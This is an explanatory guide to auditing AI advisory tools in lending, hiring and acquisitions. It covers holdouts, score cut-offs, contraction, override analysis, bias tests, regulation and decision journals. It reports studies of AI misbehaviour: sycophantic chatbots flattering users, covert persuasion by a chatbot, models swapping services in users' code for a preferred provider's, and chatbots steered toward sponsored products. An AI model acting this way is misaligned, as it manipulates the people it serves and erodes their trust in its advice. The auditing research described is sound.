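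*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job. The firms gradually introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Recruiters saw the colour but could still hire whomever they preferred. The records covered nearly 266,000 hires, about two-thirds of them from before the test. The typical worker left after about three months, so the researchers used length of stay as their main measure of a good hire.

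Workers hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer, and the share who stayed at least a year rose by 7.5 percentage points. In the raw averages, they had shorter stays than people hired before the test, because the earlier hires had had more time to build up service by the end of the data. Comparing people hired in the same month removed this distortion. The estimate barely changed when the researchers also allowed for a separate trend at each location.

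Hoffman and colleagues treated a location as having adopted the test once most of its new hires had a score, and counted everyone hired there afterwards, tested or not. An auditor should do the same with a lending tool, because officers may choose to open it on unusual applications. The benefit of the hiring test also seemed to grow over time. When that happens, the auditor should not compare later adopters with early ones, whose results are still changing.

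The firms had no applicant records from before the test, so the study could not show whether recruiters turned away fewer good applicants. A bank that logs every application can measure the changes in good and bad approvals and use them in the same total error formula as for holdouts.

### A score at which the advice changes

Suppose a tool recommends approval at a score of 620 or more and refusal below it. Applicants who score 619 and 621 are nearly identical, but officers receive opposite advice about them. If officers approve 75 of every 100 applicants just above the cut-off and 55 of every 100 just below it, the tool's advice probably caused the difference.

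Suppose also that 9 of the 75 approved applicants default, as do 5 of the 55. The recommendation to refuse then prevents 4 bad approvals and 16 good ones, so it reduces total error only if the loss ratio is below 0.25. This result applies to applicants near the cut-off, and it compares the effects of the two recommendations, not the effects of having advice and having none.

The key assumption is that nothing else changes at the cut-off. It fails if the bank also charges a higher interest rate below 620, or if staff can correct an applicant's details until the score passes. The auditor can count the applications at each score, since an unusually large number at 620 and 621 would suggest that someone is adjusting them. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off should also be similar in recorded features such as income.

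*Algorithmic Help* (Plausibly Exogenous, 2023) summarises Albright's study of a cut-off in Kentucky's bail system. Judges there already saw risk scores, but from June 2011 they also received recommendations for defendants who scored below a certain level. This let Albright separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the score. According to the Minneapolis Fed, the scale had only 25 levels, from 0 to 24. Defendants one point apart on either side of the cut-off may therefore differ in real ways. Decisions from before June 2011 help because any gap in how judges treated the two groups then cannot be due to the recommendations.

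### Similar cases decided with and without the advice

If logs show that officers decided some applications without seeing the advice, the auditor can compare these with advised applications that had the same recorded features, such as income, credit history, amount requested, branch and month. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that their method for randomised trials also works here under two conditions. First, among applications with the same recorded features, whether the officer saw the advice must be unrelated to how she would decide and how the applicant would behave. Second, whatever an application's recorded features, there must have been some chance that the officer would see the advice and some chance that she would not.

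The first condition is doubtful if officers open the tool when something about an applicant worries them. The advised applications would then be riskier than their records indicate, and the advice would seem to do harm. The condition is more plausible if officers missed the advice because of a computer failure. As a check, the auditor can leave out of the adjustment one fact from before the advice, such as whether the applicant missed a payment last year, and see whether it differs between the advised and unadvised applications after adjusting for the other facts. The advice cannot have changed this fact, so a difference means the groups were not comparable.

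Using approved applicants to predict how similar refused ones would have behaved needs the stronger assumptions described earlier, including that officers approve some applicants of every kind. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) deals with cases that experts consistently judge the same way. It proposes adding the experts' shared judgement to the data when there is reason to think their consistency reflects expertise. An auditor who did this would assume that the officers were right, which the audit is meant to test.

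### Strict and lenient officers

Many organisations assign cases by rota. If the rota is close to random, each officer receives the same mix of applicants, and differences in their results come from how they decide. The auditor can check this by comparing applicants' incomes and credit scores across officers. The rota would fail this check if, for example, a lenient officer handled the branch's long-standing customers.

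Comparing officers shows the effect of advice only if some of them see it and others do not. But the auditor can also use differences between officers to compare their decisions with the tool's. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for this called contraction. To compare the tool with a stricter officer, the auditor starts with a lenient officer's approvals, whose outcomes the bank has seen, and has the tool remove the riskiest until it is as strict as the other officer.

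Suppose two loan officers each assess 1,000 comparable applicants. The lenient officer approves 800, of whom 100 default, and the strict officer approves 600, of whom 60 default. The tool ranks the lenient officer's 800 approved applicants by risk and removes the 200 riskiest. Of the remaining 600, 48 default.

| Decisions on 1,000 applications | Approved | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient officer | 800 | 100 |
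| Lenient officer, then 200 struck out at random | 600 | 75 |
| Strict officer | 600 | 60 |
| Lenient officer, then 200 struck out by the tool | 600 | 48 |

The strict officer does better than chance, and the tool does better still. Both approve 600 people, so the tool's 12 fewer defaults also mean 12 more borrowers who repay. The tool is therefore better at any loss ratio, so management does not have to agree on one first.

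The method also takes account of what the strict officer knows beyond the file. Leskovec, who helped to develop it, gave Stanford Engineering the example of a judge who notices whether a defendant's family has come to court in support. An algorithm restricted to the file could not use that fact. If such impressions help the strict officer enough, the loans she approves should default less often than those the tool leaves. In the loan example they default more often, so her extra knowledge does not make up for the tool's advantage.

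When each officer has only 1,000 applications, a gap of 12 defaults could easily be due to chance. An auditor would need about 5,600 applications per officer to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large. Pooling several lenient officers into one group and several strict officers into another could provide that many for each group.

The tool in this example also keeps the lenient officer's 200 refusals, which may have removed some bad risks that the tool would have missed. Suppose that, choosing 600 from all 1,000 applicants, the tool would approve 30 people she refused, and that 45 of the other 570 default. The outcomes for those 30 are unknown, so the tool's total could be anywhere from 45 to 75 defaults, and the auditor could not say whether it is lower than the strict officer's 60. Contraction works best when the lenient officer approves almost everyone, or when the tool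 would refuse the same people she does.

Contraction tests how well the tool decides alone, not how its advice affects people's decisions. If the strict officer already sees the tool's recommendations when she decides, contraction compares the tool alone with an officer using the tool, and does not show how she would decide without it.

### Bail decisions in New York City

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used contraction to study bail in New York City. Its algorithm combined many decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, *Man and Machine*, 2026). In simulations, the algorithm could reduce crime, which here mainly meant failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime.

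The researchers could not get these headline figures from contraction alone, because the algorithm would release some people whom judges had jailed. They estimated how those people would have behaved from the behaviour of released defendants with similar records. The contraction results are better evidence against the argument that judges know more than the file shows, because they use only defendants whom a lenient judge had released. The simulations also assume that the court always follows the algorithm, so the gains from merely advising judges could be much smaller.

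Rambachan tested New York City judges differently, by asking whether any consistent attitude to risk could explain their decisions. In a hypothetical example from lending, 20% of the group A applicants an officer approves default. She also approves 50 of 100 applicants from group B, and 2 of those 50 default. A more lenient colleague approves 95 of 100 comparable group B applicants, and 3 default. Even if the 5 he refused would all have defaulted, at most 8 in 100 group B applicants would default. At most 6 of the 50 whom the first officer refused would therefore have defaulted, or 12%, which is lower than the 20% default rate among the group A applicants she approved.

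She has accepted people with a 20% default rate and refused people with a rate of at most 12%. If she were using private information well and applying the same limit to everyone, the people she refused would be riskier than those she approved. So private information cannot justify her pattern of decisions, but a difference in how much the two groups' defaults cost could. The auditor has to decide which features may affect that cost before running the test.

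Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the city's judges made systematic mistakes of this kind in predicting misconduct, as Courthouse News reported. The figure is a minimum because the test detects only mistakes that no allowed set of preferences can explain. It does not mean that the other 80% predict well, or that showing them a score would help.

### Why override success rates mislead

An organisation with a tool usually wants to know whether its staff are right to overrule it. Suppose loan officers approve 100 applicants whom the tool would refuse, and 12 of them default, compared with 6% of other approved borrowers. The higher default rate does not show that the overrides were mistakes, because it is expected among applicants the tool rated as bad risks. Refusing all 100 would have avoided the 12 defaults but turned away 88 good borrowers. The overrides were therefore better than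 refusal if turning away a good borrower costs more than about 14% as much as a default.

A low default rate can also mislead. An officer who overrides the tool only for applicants who narrowly miss the cut-off will have a lower default rate than a colleague who takes on harder cases, even if the colleague has better judgement. When officers refuse people the tool would approve, the auditor can't observe whether those people would have repaid, which is known as the selective labels problem. The auditor therefore needs to estimate how comparable cases would have turned out without the override.

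### Recruiters who overruled the hiring test

Hoffman and colleagues addressed this by comparing recruiters who often overruled the test with those who rarely did. They counted an exception whenever a recruiter hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. They divided a recruiter's exceptions by the most that the recruiter could have made with the same applicants and number of hires. This exception rate averaged 22%.

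Among recruiters at the same location, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time, after adjusting for the number and quality of their applicants. If recruiters had made exceptions only because they knew something useful about the applicants, those who made more exceptions should have hired better people. The test also lengthened hires' stays less at locations where recruiters later made many exceptions.

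One possible defence of the recruiters is that their green applicants were unusually weak in a way that an interview would reveal but the test would not. To check this, the researchers looked at applicants whom recruiters had first passed over and then hired in a later month, so their length of stay was known. Passed-over greens stayed 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows 12% longer. Greens also stayed about 4% longer than yellows hired ahead of them, but that estimate was imprecise. This only partly solves the problem of missing outcomes, because people hired on a second look may differ from those whom recruiters never hired.

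The green applicants might also have turned down job offers that the records did not show. The pattern held when Hoffman and colleagues kept only groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where recruiters were less likely to have run out of green applicants. Recruiters might have accepted shorter stays in return for faster workers, but the researchers found no sign of this among the quarter of hires with productivity records.

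The job was simple, and the recruiters generally did not supervise the people they hired. A manager choosing a senior colleague may know much more than these recruiters did about things a test would miss. Even in this study, some individual exceptions may have been right, because the results describe recruiters' exceptions on average.

### Judges who overrode a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who were advised by an algorithm. The data ran from October 2016 to March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. Their paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compares the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released with the rate the algorithm would have produced by releasing the same share of defendants. Because the shares are equal, a judge who overrides the algorithm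 only because she is more lenient would match its rate. A judge does better or worse only if she is better or worse than the algorithm at identifying risky defendants.

The algorithm would have released some defendants whom judges detained, so the researchers used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate how those defendants would have behaved. For a comparable example in lending, suppose that among applicants above a given score, officers who approve 80% see a default rate of 5%, and officers who approve 90% see 6%. Extending this trend to 100% approval gives 7%, an estimate of the default rate if the bank approved everyone above that score. The key assumption is that the trend stays linear beyond the most lenient officer's approval rate.

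Angelova and colleagues checked this by fitting different lines. They also stopped at the most lenient judge and calculated a range for the remaining defendants. The results were similar each time.

On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing whom to override at random. The other 10%, who did better than the algorithm, had about as much experience as their colleagues but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

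To test whether judges were using information absent from the file, the researchers built a second algorithm that predicted each group's release decisions from the recorded facts alone. The more skilled judges did better than the algorithm that imitated them, so their departures from its predictions seem to have reflected real information about the defendant. The less skilled judges did worse than the algorithm that imitated them, which suggests their departures were mostly noise (unwanted variation in judgement). For example, they detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

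In a survey, the skilled judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the others said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. This supports the idea that some private information is useful, though judges' accounts may not match what they do in court.

All these judges saw the algorithm's advice, so the study compares judges using the algorithm with the algorithm alone. The advice may have improved their decisions even though most of them would have done better by always following it. The large differences between judges also make a single policy on overrides hard to defend. An organisation could instead restrict overrides by people with poor records, if it has enough cases per person to tell skill from luck.

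### What loan officers add to the AI's terms

Chen and colleagues studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers at a Chinese small-business lender approved in 2024. The AI recommended whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long, and the officer could change any of these after a short online interview. The researchers estimate that, compared with following the AI's recommendations, the officers' decisions raised profit by an average of 0.21% of the loan amount but lowered it on about 43% of loans.

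The officers lent about 27% more on average than the AI recommended, at lower interest rates. The difference in loan size explained most of the difference in profit. Very few borrowers in the sample failed to repay the principal, so lending more was usually profitable. The same decisions might turn out much worse in a recession.

The estimate also relies on the disputed assumption that borrowers would have defaulted just as often under the AI's terms. The AI recommended refusing about 61% of the loans in the sample. For these, the researchers assumed that the lender would have lent the money to other people at the previous month's average interest rate, but they still based repayment on the borrower the officer had approved. The estimate therefore leaves out any benefit from the AI refusing bad borrowers. The findings about when officers add value were similar in a sample with little risk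 of default, so the assumption is less of a concern for those findings than for the average gain.

Privacy rules prevented the lender from keeping rejected applications. Chen and colleagues argue that this hardly matters because officers rarely refuse anyone the AI would approve, so the AI would also have refused nearly all the missing applicants. Their claim about the officers comes from the lender, and an auditor could not confirm it from the remaining records.

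The lender kept the officers' written reasons, which allowed a more direct test of whether officers use facts that the AI lacks. Officers added more profit when they noted family support for the borrower, good business prospects or an explanation for a lawsuit. When they noted family support, the profit they added was larger than on other loans by about 0.46% of the loan amount. The officers' contribution was about 1 percentage point lower when they came from the same town as the borrower, and about 1.5 points lower when the borrower also had loans elsewhere.

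These notes are imperfect evidence because an officer who has already decided to lend more may write a fuller justification. The lender assigns applications to officers at random, so an auditor could also check whether officers who regularly ask about family support earn more from the same mix of applicants. If they do, the difference could still come from some other skill, but not from easier cases.

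## Testing whether the advice pushes decisions one way

Suppose an AI tool leads a bank's officers to refuse loans to 30 more creditworthy women and 30 fewer creditworthy men. The bank's total error does not change, so a holdout that measures only total error would miss the shift. Advice can also push decisions towards one supplier, towards whichever option is listed first, or towards what the manager already wanted to do. An auditor can test for such a slant without knowing any outcomes, by comparing the tool's answers with one another.

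### Four tests that need no outcome data

| Test | What the auditor does |
|---|---|
| Repetition | Submits exactly the same query several times |
| Paired cases | Submits the same file twice with one irrelevant feature changed, such as the applicant's first name |
| Reversed order | Lists the same options in the opposite order |
| Opposite preference | Says she is inclined to approve, then in a new conversation says she is inclined to refuse, without giving reasons |

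An auditor first needs to measure how often recommendations change when the input stays the same, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose she submits 200 loan applications twice, unchanged, and the recommendation differs in 12 of them. She then submits each application once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and the recommendation differs in 30. The woman's version does worse in 24 of these and better in 6. Random variation alone would produce about as many changes in each direction, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in 700 such tests. The slant against women is (24 − 6) ÷ 200, or 9 percentage points.

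The changed feature has to be irrelevant to the decision. Even then, the test detects only a direct response to that feature. A tool could ignore first names and still recommend fewer women because it marks applicants down for career breaks.

Suppose an order test finds that a tool recommends supplier A 70% of the time when A is listed first and 50% of the time when A is listed second. Listing A first raises its rate by 20 percentage points. The tool also favours A on average, which may be because A made the better offer. The auditor can check this by swapping the suppliers' names on the two offers.

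Another version adds an option that should make no difference. Suppose one candidate has more experience and another has better qualifications. Adding a third candidate who is worse than the first in both respects gives no reason to change the choice between the first two. Valkanova (2024) tested language models with such decoys in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*.

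The auditor should use the same software and settings as the staff, but switch off any memory feature and start a new conversation for each query. She should also decide the wording of the queries and the number of repetitions in advance. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) tested language models for anchoring, the pull of an initial number on a later estimate. It combined different models, prompts, questions and outlier rules into 2,430 versions of the test to show how such choices can lead to different conclusions.

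### An order that changed borrowing

*Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market* (Li, 2026) tested language models that acted as borrowers. In each decision, a model could borrow to buy more collateral, sell collateral to repay debt, or do nothing. The prompt named these actions in three places: a sentence listing the options, a template showing how to format the answer, and a line about quantities.

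Li varied the order of the options in each place separately across 648 decisions. When the template example listed borrowing first instead of last, the share of decisions in which the models asked to borrow rose by an average of 18.5 percentage points. The same change in either of the other places raised the share by only 2.8 points. Staff using an advisory tool would not normally see such a template, because it is part of the software that passes their question to the model. An auditor who reorders only the visible question could therefore miss most of the effect.

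Better prompt design can reduce the problem. In a later test of 1,296 decisions, Li removed the ordered list from the template and made it clearer that the models could choose not to trade. The effect of listing borrowing first throughout the prompt fell from 29.2 to 15.3 points.

The 18.5-point result comes from three small models that made decisions themselves, so it does not show how much a person would borrow after reading their advice. Larger models mostly did nothing in similar tests, whatever the order. But when Li put them in a market with news, they traded, and the order affected their debt about a quarter as much as it did the small models' debt.

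### Sponsors and favoured suppliers

Advertising gives the operator of a chatbot a reason to slant its advice. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. The paper also found that when an operator steered a chatbot towards sponsored products, a short request for a table defeated the steering in twelve models. An auditor can ask the tool to set out all the offers in a table, then check whether it still recommends the same supplier.

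A tool can favour a supplier even if nobody has paid for the preference. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) found that language models writing code preferred certain providers, such as Google, and sometimes replaced a service in the user's code with one from a preferred provider. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) cites evidence that models overlook less popular software libraries that would work equally well. A slant towards a large supplier may therefore reflect its popularity, but the buyer can still end up with a worse deal.

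Models' advice can also favour AI itself. *BiasLab* (2026) presented models with opposite framings of workplace questions and found that the answers uniformly favoured AI-assisted hiring. A company should not rely on a language model's advice when deciding whether to use one in recruitment.

### Flattering advice

A manager who tells a chatbot she wants to buy a company may get back mostly reasons to buy it. This tendency to agree with the user is called sycophancy. User ratings are a poor way to detect it, since people may rate an answer highly just because it agrees with them (*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, 2026).

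Sycophantic advice does not necessarily reinforce what people already wanted to do. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave each of 1,500 participants ten decisions from a set of 30, including investment choices and stock market forecasts. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without AI, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

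The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning. Yet it reduced the gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, and it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the chatbot's useful information outweighed its sycophancy. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82.3% had expected the gap to widen.

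The more sycophantic chatbot reduced the gap by less, so flattery affected decisions. Participants also found that chatbot less useful and enjoyable, which suggests they did not want more flattery than they already got.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found, in two studies with 1,604 people, that sycophantic answers about personal conflicts made people less willing to repair them. But as Conlon and Schwardmann point out, the studies compared sycophantic AI with AI that challenged the user, so they do not show whether people would have done better without any AI.

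These findings may not apply in a boardroom, where a director who has spent months arguing for an acquisition may respond to flattery differently from someone who formed a preference a minute earlier. An auditor could test this by repeating Conlon and Schwardmann's design with the company's own managers and past proposals.

### How far a slant moves people

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far AI advice moved people's estimates of the percentage of tumour cells in pathology images. On average, people moved about halfway (0.51) from their own estimate to the tool's. Someone who first said 40% and then saw advice of 60% would end up at about 50%. People moved further towards the tool's estimate under time pressure.

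Moving halfway towards the tool's estimate can be sensible if the tool and the person are about equally accurate. But people who do this also end up with about half of any slant in its advice. If the tool's estimates were all 10 points too high, these people's final estimates would be about 5 points higher than with unslanted advice.

Covert political persuasion by a chatbot can have little effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, it had shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which shifted opinion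 by 21 points.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the political risk, because a chatbot cannot force people to talk about politics. But a loan officer who consults a business tool on every application gets its advice on exactly the decision she is about to make, so the small effect of covert persuasion is a poor guide to the effect a slanted business tool could have.

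Business choices differ from political opinions in other ways too. The participants already had a view on the policy, but a manager choosing between two unfamiliar suppliers may have none. She can also follow a recommendation without being persuaded by it, because checking it would take too long. But expertise and the need to justify decisions to colleagues may make professionals harder to sway.

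People may also be less inclined to argue with AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to AI argued less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade it.

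Shopping is a closer parallel to choosing a supplier. Salvi and colleagues (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, compared a chatbot that tried to sell sponsored products with ordinary search results that ranked those products higher. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports that the chatbot substantially increased the share of people who chose sponsored e-books in experiments with 2,012 participants. Yet chatbot users were not significantly less likely to keep their book when offered $1 instead, so the chatbot changed people's choices without measurably reducing how much they valued the books they chose.

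### From recommendations to hires

Suppose a hiring tool recommends 40% of women and 50% of men, a ratio of 0.80. Managers hire everyone the tool recommends, but they also hire 10% of the women and 40% of the men it did not recommend.

| Per 100 applicants of each sex | Women | Men | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended by the tool and hired | 40 | 50 | 0.80 |
| Rejected by the tool but hired anyway | 6 | 20 | 0.30 |
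| All hires | 46 | 70 | 0.66 |

An audit of only the tool's recommendations would find a ratio of 0.80 and miss most of the gap in hiring. With 100 applicants of each sex, chance could easily explain the difference in recommendations (p ≈ 0.16) but not the difference in hires (p < 0.001).

To judge how the advice affected the ratio of 0.66, the auditor needs a holdout group or earlier records to estimate whom managers would have hired without the tool. If they would have hired 30% of women and 60% of men, a ratio of 0.50, the advice narrowed the gap, but if they would have hired equal shares, the advice created it. She should also compare applicants with similar qualifications.

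Ratios of approval rates can also hide large differences in refusals. A bank that approves 90% of women and 98% of men refuses women five times as often as men, even though its ratio of 0.92 looks reassuring.

Biased AI recommendations can lead managers to favour one group when they otherwise would not. *BiasLab* cites an experiment in which people working without AI chose candidates of different races at equal rates. With a biased AI, they chose candidates from the group it favoured up to 90% of the time. That figure comes from an extreme condition in which the AI recommended every qualified candidate from one group and none from the other.

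People can also reduce a tool's slant. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, a Danish job portal whose recruiters search a CV database and contact suitable people. The researchers divided the rate at which recruiters contacted women by the rate for men.

| Who chose the candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone, taking its highest-ranked candidates | 0.70 |
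| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the AI's list first | 0.85 |

Among recruiters who looked at the list, the ratio was 0.79 for candidates they took from it and 0.88 for those they found in their own later searches. Kaya and Bogers think seeing the list improved these searches. But recruiters chose when to use the list, partly according to the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed, so differences between the vacancies may explain the gap between 0.81 and 0.85. The ratios also compare everyone with an available CV, whether or not they suited the job.

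### What the law asks for

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by the highest group's rate. Employers must publish a summary of the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio. The familiar threshold of 0.80 comes from US federal guidelines, and Kaya and Bogers stress that it is only a rule of thumb.

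An auditor can calculate these ratios from the tool's output alone. The employer in the hiring example could therefore publish a ratio of 0.80 without mentioning the 0.66 for its hires. The law may also not cover many advisory tools, because the city's rules apply only if a tool's output is the sole factor, counts for more than any other factor, or is used to overrule other conclusions.

A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one. The city had particular trouble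 when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to a summary of the audit reposted by the blog 100percentbronx (2025). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, say the city has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

The EU's AI Act focuses more on the people who use the advice. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias. Organisations that use these systems must monitor how they operate, assign competent people to oversee them, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. High-risk uses include recruitment and assessing individuals' creditworthiness, but not advice on acquisitions or share purchases.

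These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for hiring and credit tools and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. The EU postponed the first date by 16 months but left the human oversight duties unchanged, according to Mills (*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026).

Neither law requires an organisation to find out whether people decide better with the advice. An employer could warn its managers about automation bias, monitor the tool for faults and still not know that its advice had widened the gap between men and women. The logs that the AI Act requires could help an auditor investigate, but keeping them for six months is not long enough for most loans and hires, so an organisation should keep them longer.

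### When many people rely on one tool

Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three would refuse only one creditworthy applicant in 1,000. If they all follow the same tool, all three could refuse as many as one in ten. Each bank's error rate is 10% in both cases, so an audit of a single bank would not reveal the difference.

Shared errors can also harm the bank itself. Suppose 25 officers estimate the default risk of similar loans, and each officer's estimate typically misses by 5 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the error in their average is only about 1 point. Now suppose they all use a tool that adds a typical shared error of 3 points but reduces their individual errors to 4. Each officer is as accurate as before, because the two kinds of error combine to 5 points (3² + 4² = 5²). But the error in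 their average rises to about 3.1 points, because averaging does not cancel the shared error.

Li's simulated market shows how averaging results can hide the effect of the order in which actions are listed. In 12 markets, all 15 borrowers saw the actions in the same order. In 12 matching markets, Li spread the six possible orders among the borrowers. Average debt growth was almost identical in the two sets, but it varied twice as much between the markets with a shared order. Among those markets, the ones that listed borrowing first ended with 58% more debt than the ones that listed repayment first.

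To detect shared errors within a bank, an auditor can give pairs of officers the same test cases, with and without advice. Suppose each officer is wrong on 20% of cases in both conditions. If both are wrong on 4% of cases without advice, the second officer would catch 80% of the first one's mistakes. If both are wrong on 15% with advice, the second officer would catch only 25%. The auditor needs the comparison without advice because officers may make the same mistakes on hard cases even when they have no tool.

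Buying several tools may not solve the problem. Li used three families of models in equal numbers, but one family accounted for 86% of the purchases on credit. A bank that requires two officers to sign large loans can better protect the second opinion by having the second officer record her decision before she sees the tool's advice or her colleague's view.

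## Decision journals and judgements recorded in advance

A decision journal records a choice, the reasons for it and the forecasts behind it before anyone knows the outcome. If people write down their judgements both before and after they consult an AI tool, an auditor can measure how much the advice changed those judgements and, once enough outcomes are known, whether it made them more accurate. This method can be used when an organisation makes too few decisions for a holdout, in which some decisions are made without the tool for comparison. For example, the directors of a company that buys a competitor once every few years could still record their judgements about each purchase.

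The best-known advice to keep a decision journal comes from investing. The Week's *How your organization can improve decision-making* reports that Michael Mauboussin, an investment strategist, asked the psychologist Daniel Kahneman how people can improve their performance. Kahneman told him to buy a very cheap notebook and keep track of his decisions. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, publishes a template that covers the alternatives considered, the range of outcomes, and the expected result with probabilities. One forecast per decision is enough for people who keep such journals to learn from their own decisions, but an auditor of AI advice needs two.

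### What an entry should contain

Suppose a company is deciding whether to buy one of its software suppliers.

| When | Field | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | Options | Buy the supplier, sign a long contract with it, or do nothing |
| | First choice | Sign a long contract |
| | First forecast | 60% that the supplier's sales will grow by at least 10% next year |
| With the advice | Advice | Buy; 90% that sales will grow by that much |
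| | Source | Tool and version, full prompt, documents supplied |
| After the advice | Final choice | Buy |
| | Final forecast | 80% |
| | Reason for the change | Most customers have two years left on their contracts |
| | What would show it to be wrong | The contracts let customers leave if the owner changes |
| | Review date | When next year's accounts are ready |

The software should timestamp and lock the first part of the journal entry before it shows the advice. It should also save the whole prompt, because a manager who mentions which way she is leaning may make the tool more likely to agree with her.

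Forecasts have to be precise enough to score. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined forecasts by Canadian government analysts about the Middle East and Africa. About 16% had no probability because the analysts had used words such as "could" or "might". For about 20% of the forecasts with a number, experts could not say clearly whether the event had happened, because the forecast was too vague or the evidence too mixed.

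Some forecasts can also be checked only if the company makes a particular choice. If the directors predict that buying a supplier will raise profits and then decide not to buy it, nobody can score the prediction. Each journal entry should therefore include at least one forecast that the company can check whatever it decides. A forecast of the supplier's sales would work if the supplier publishes accounts, though buying the supplier could change its sales.

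### How far the advice moved the forecast

In the example, the tool's forecast was 30 percentage points above the director's first one, and she moved 20 points towards it. The pull of the advice was therefore two thirds:

**Pull = (final forecast − first forecast) ÷ (advice − first forecast)**

This figure becomes erratic when the advice is close to the first forecast. To summarise many entries, the auditor can add up the distances people moved towards the advice and divide by the sum of the gaps between their first forecasts and the advice. The calculation doesn't require outcomes, so the auditor can report the result within months.

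Writing down a first judgement may itself change how people use advice. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) lists deciding before seeing the AI's answer among the methods researchers have studied for reducing over-reliance. Advice may therefore influence decisions recorded in a journal less than it influences other decisions. The auditor can check this by omitting the first judgement for a random subset of decisions, then comparing how often the final choices match the advice with and without it.

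### Scoring a forecast that got worse

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the supplier's sales do not grow by 10%, the first forecast scores 0.6², or 0.36, and the final one scores 0.8², or 0.64, so the forecast was worse after the advice.

That does not show that the advice was bad. If sales had grown by 10%, the score would have improved from 0.16 to 0.04. Moving from 60% to 80% worsens the score by 0.28 when the event doesn't happen and improves it by 0.12 when it does, so the move improves the score on average if the true chance is above 70%. If the true chance was 80%, the director's final forecast was exactly right, yet one time in five it would still score worse than her first forecast.

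An auditor can separate good advice from luck only by averaging over many journal entries. If advice moved every forecast from 60% to 80% and the true chance was always 80%, the average improvement in Brier score would be 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.16. The auditor would need about 126 independent forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. A company can collect several forecasts for each decision, but forecasts about the same purchase tend to be right or wrong together, so ten of them provide less information than ten independent ones.

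With enough entries, the auditor can also find out what kind of improvement the advice produced. Forecasts are well calibrated if events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. They discriminate well if events that happen receive higher probabilities than events that do not. Mandel and Barnes use a standard formula to separate the two:

**Average Brier score = variance of outcomes − discrimination + calibration error**

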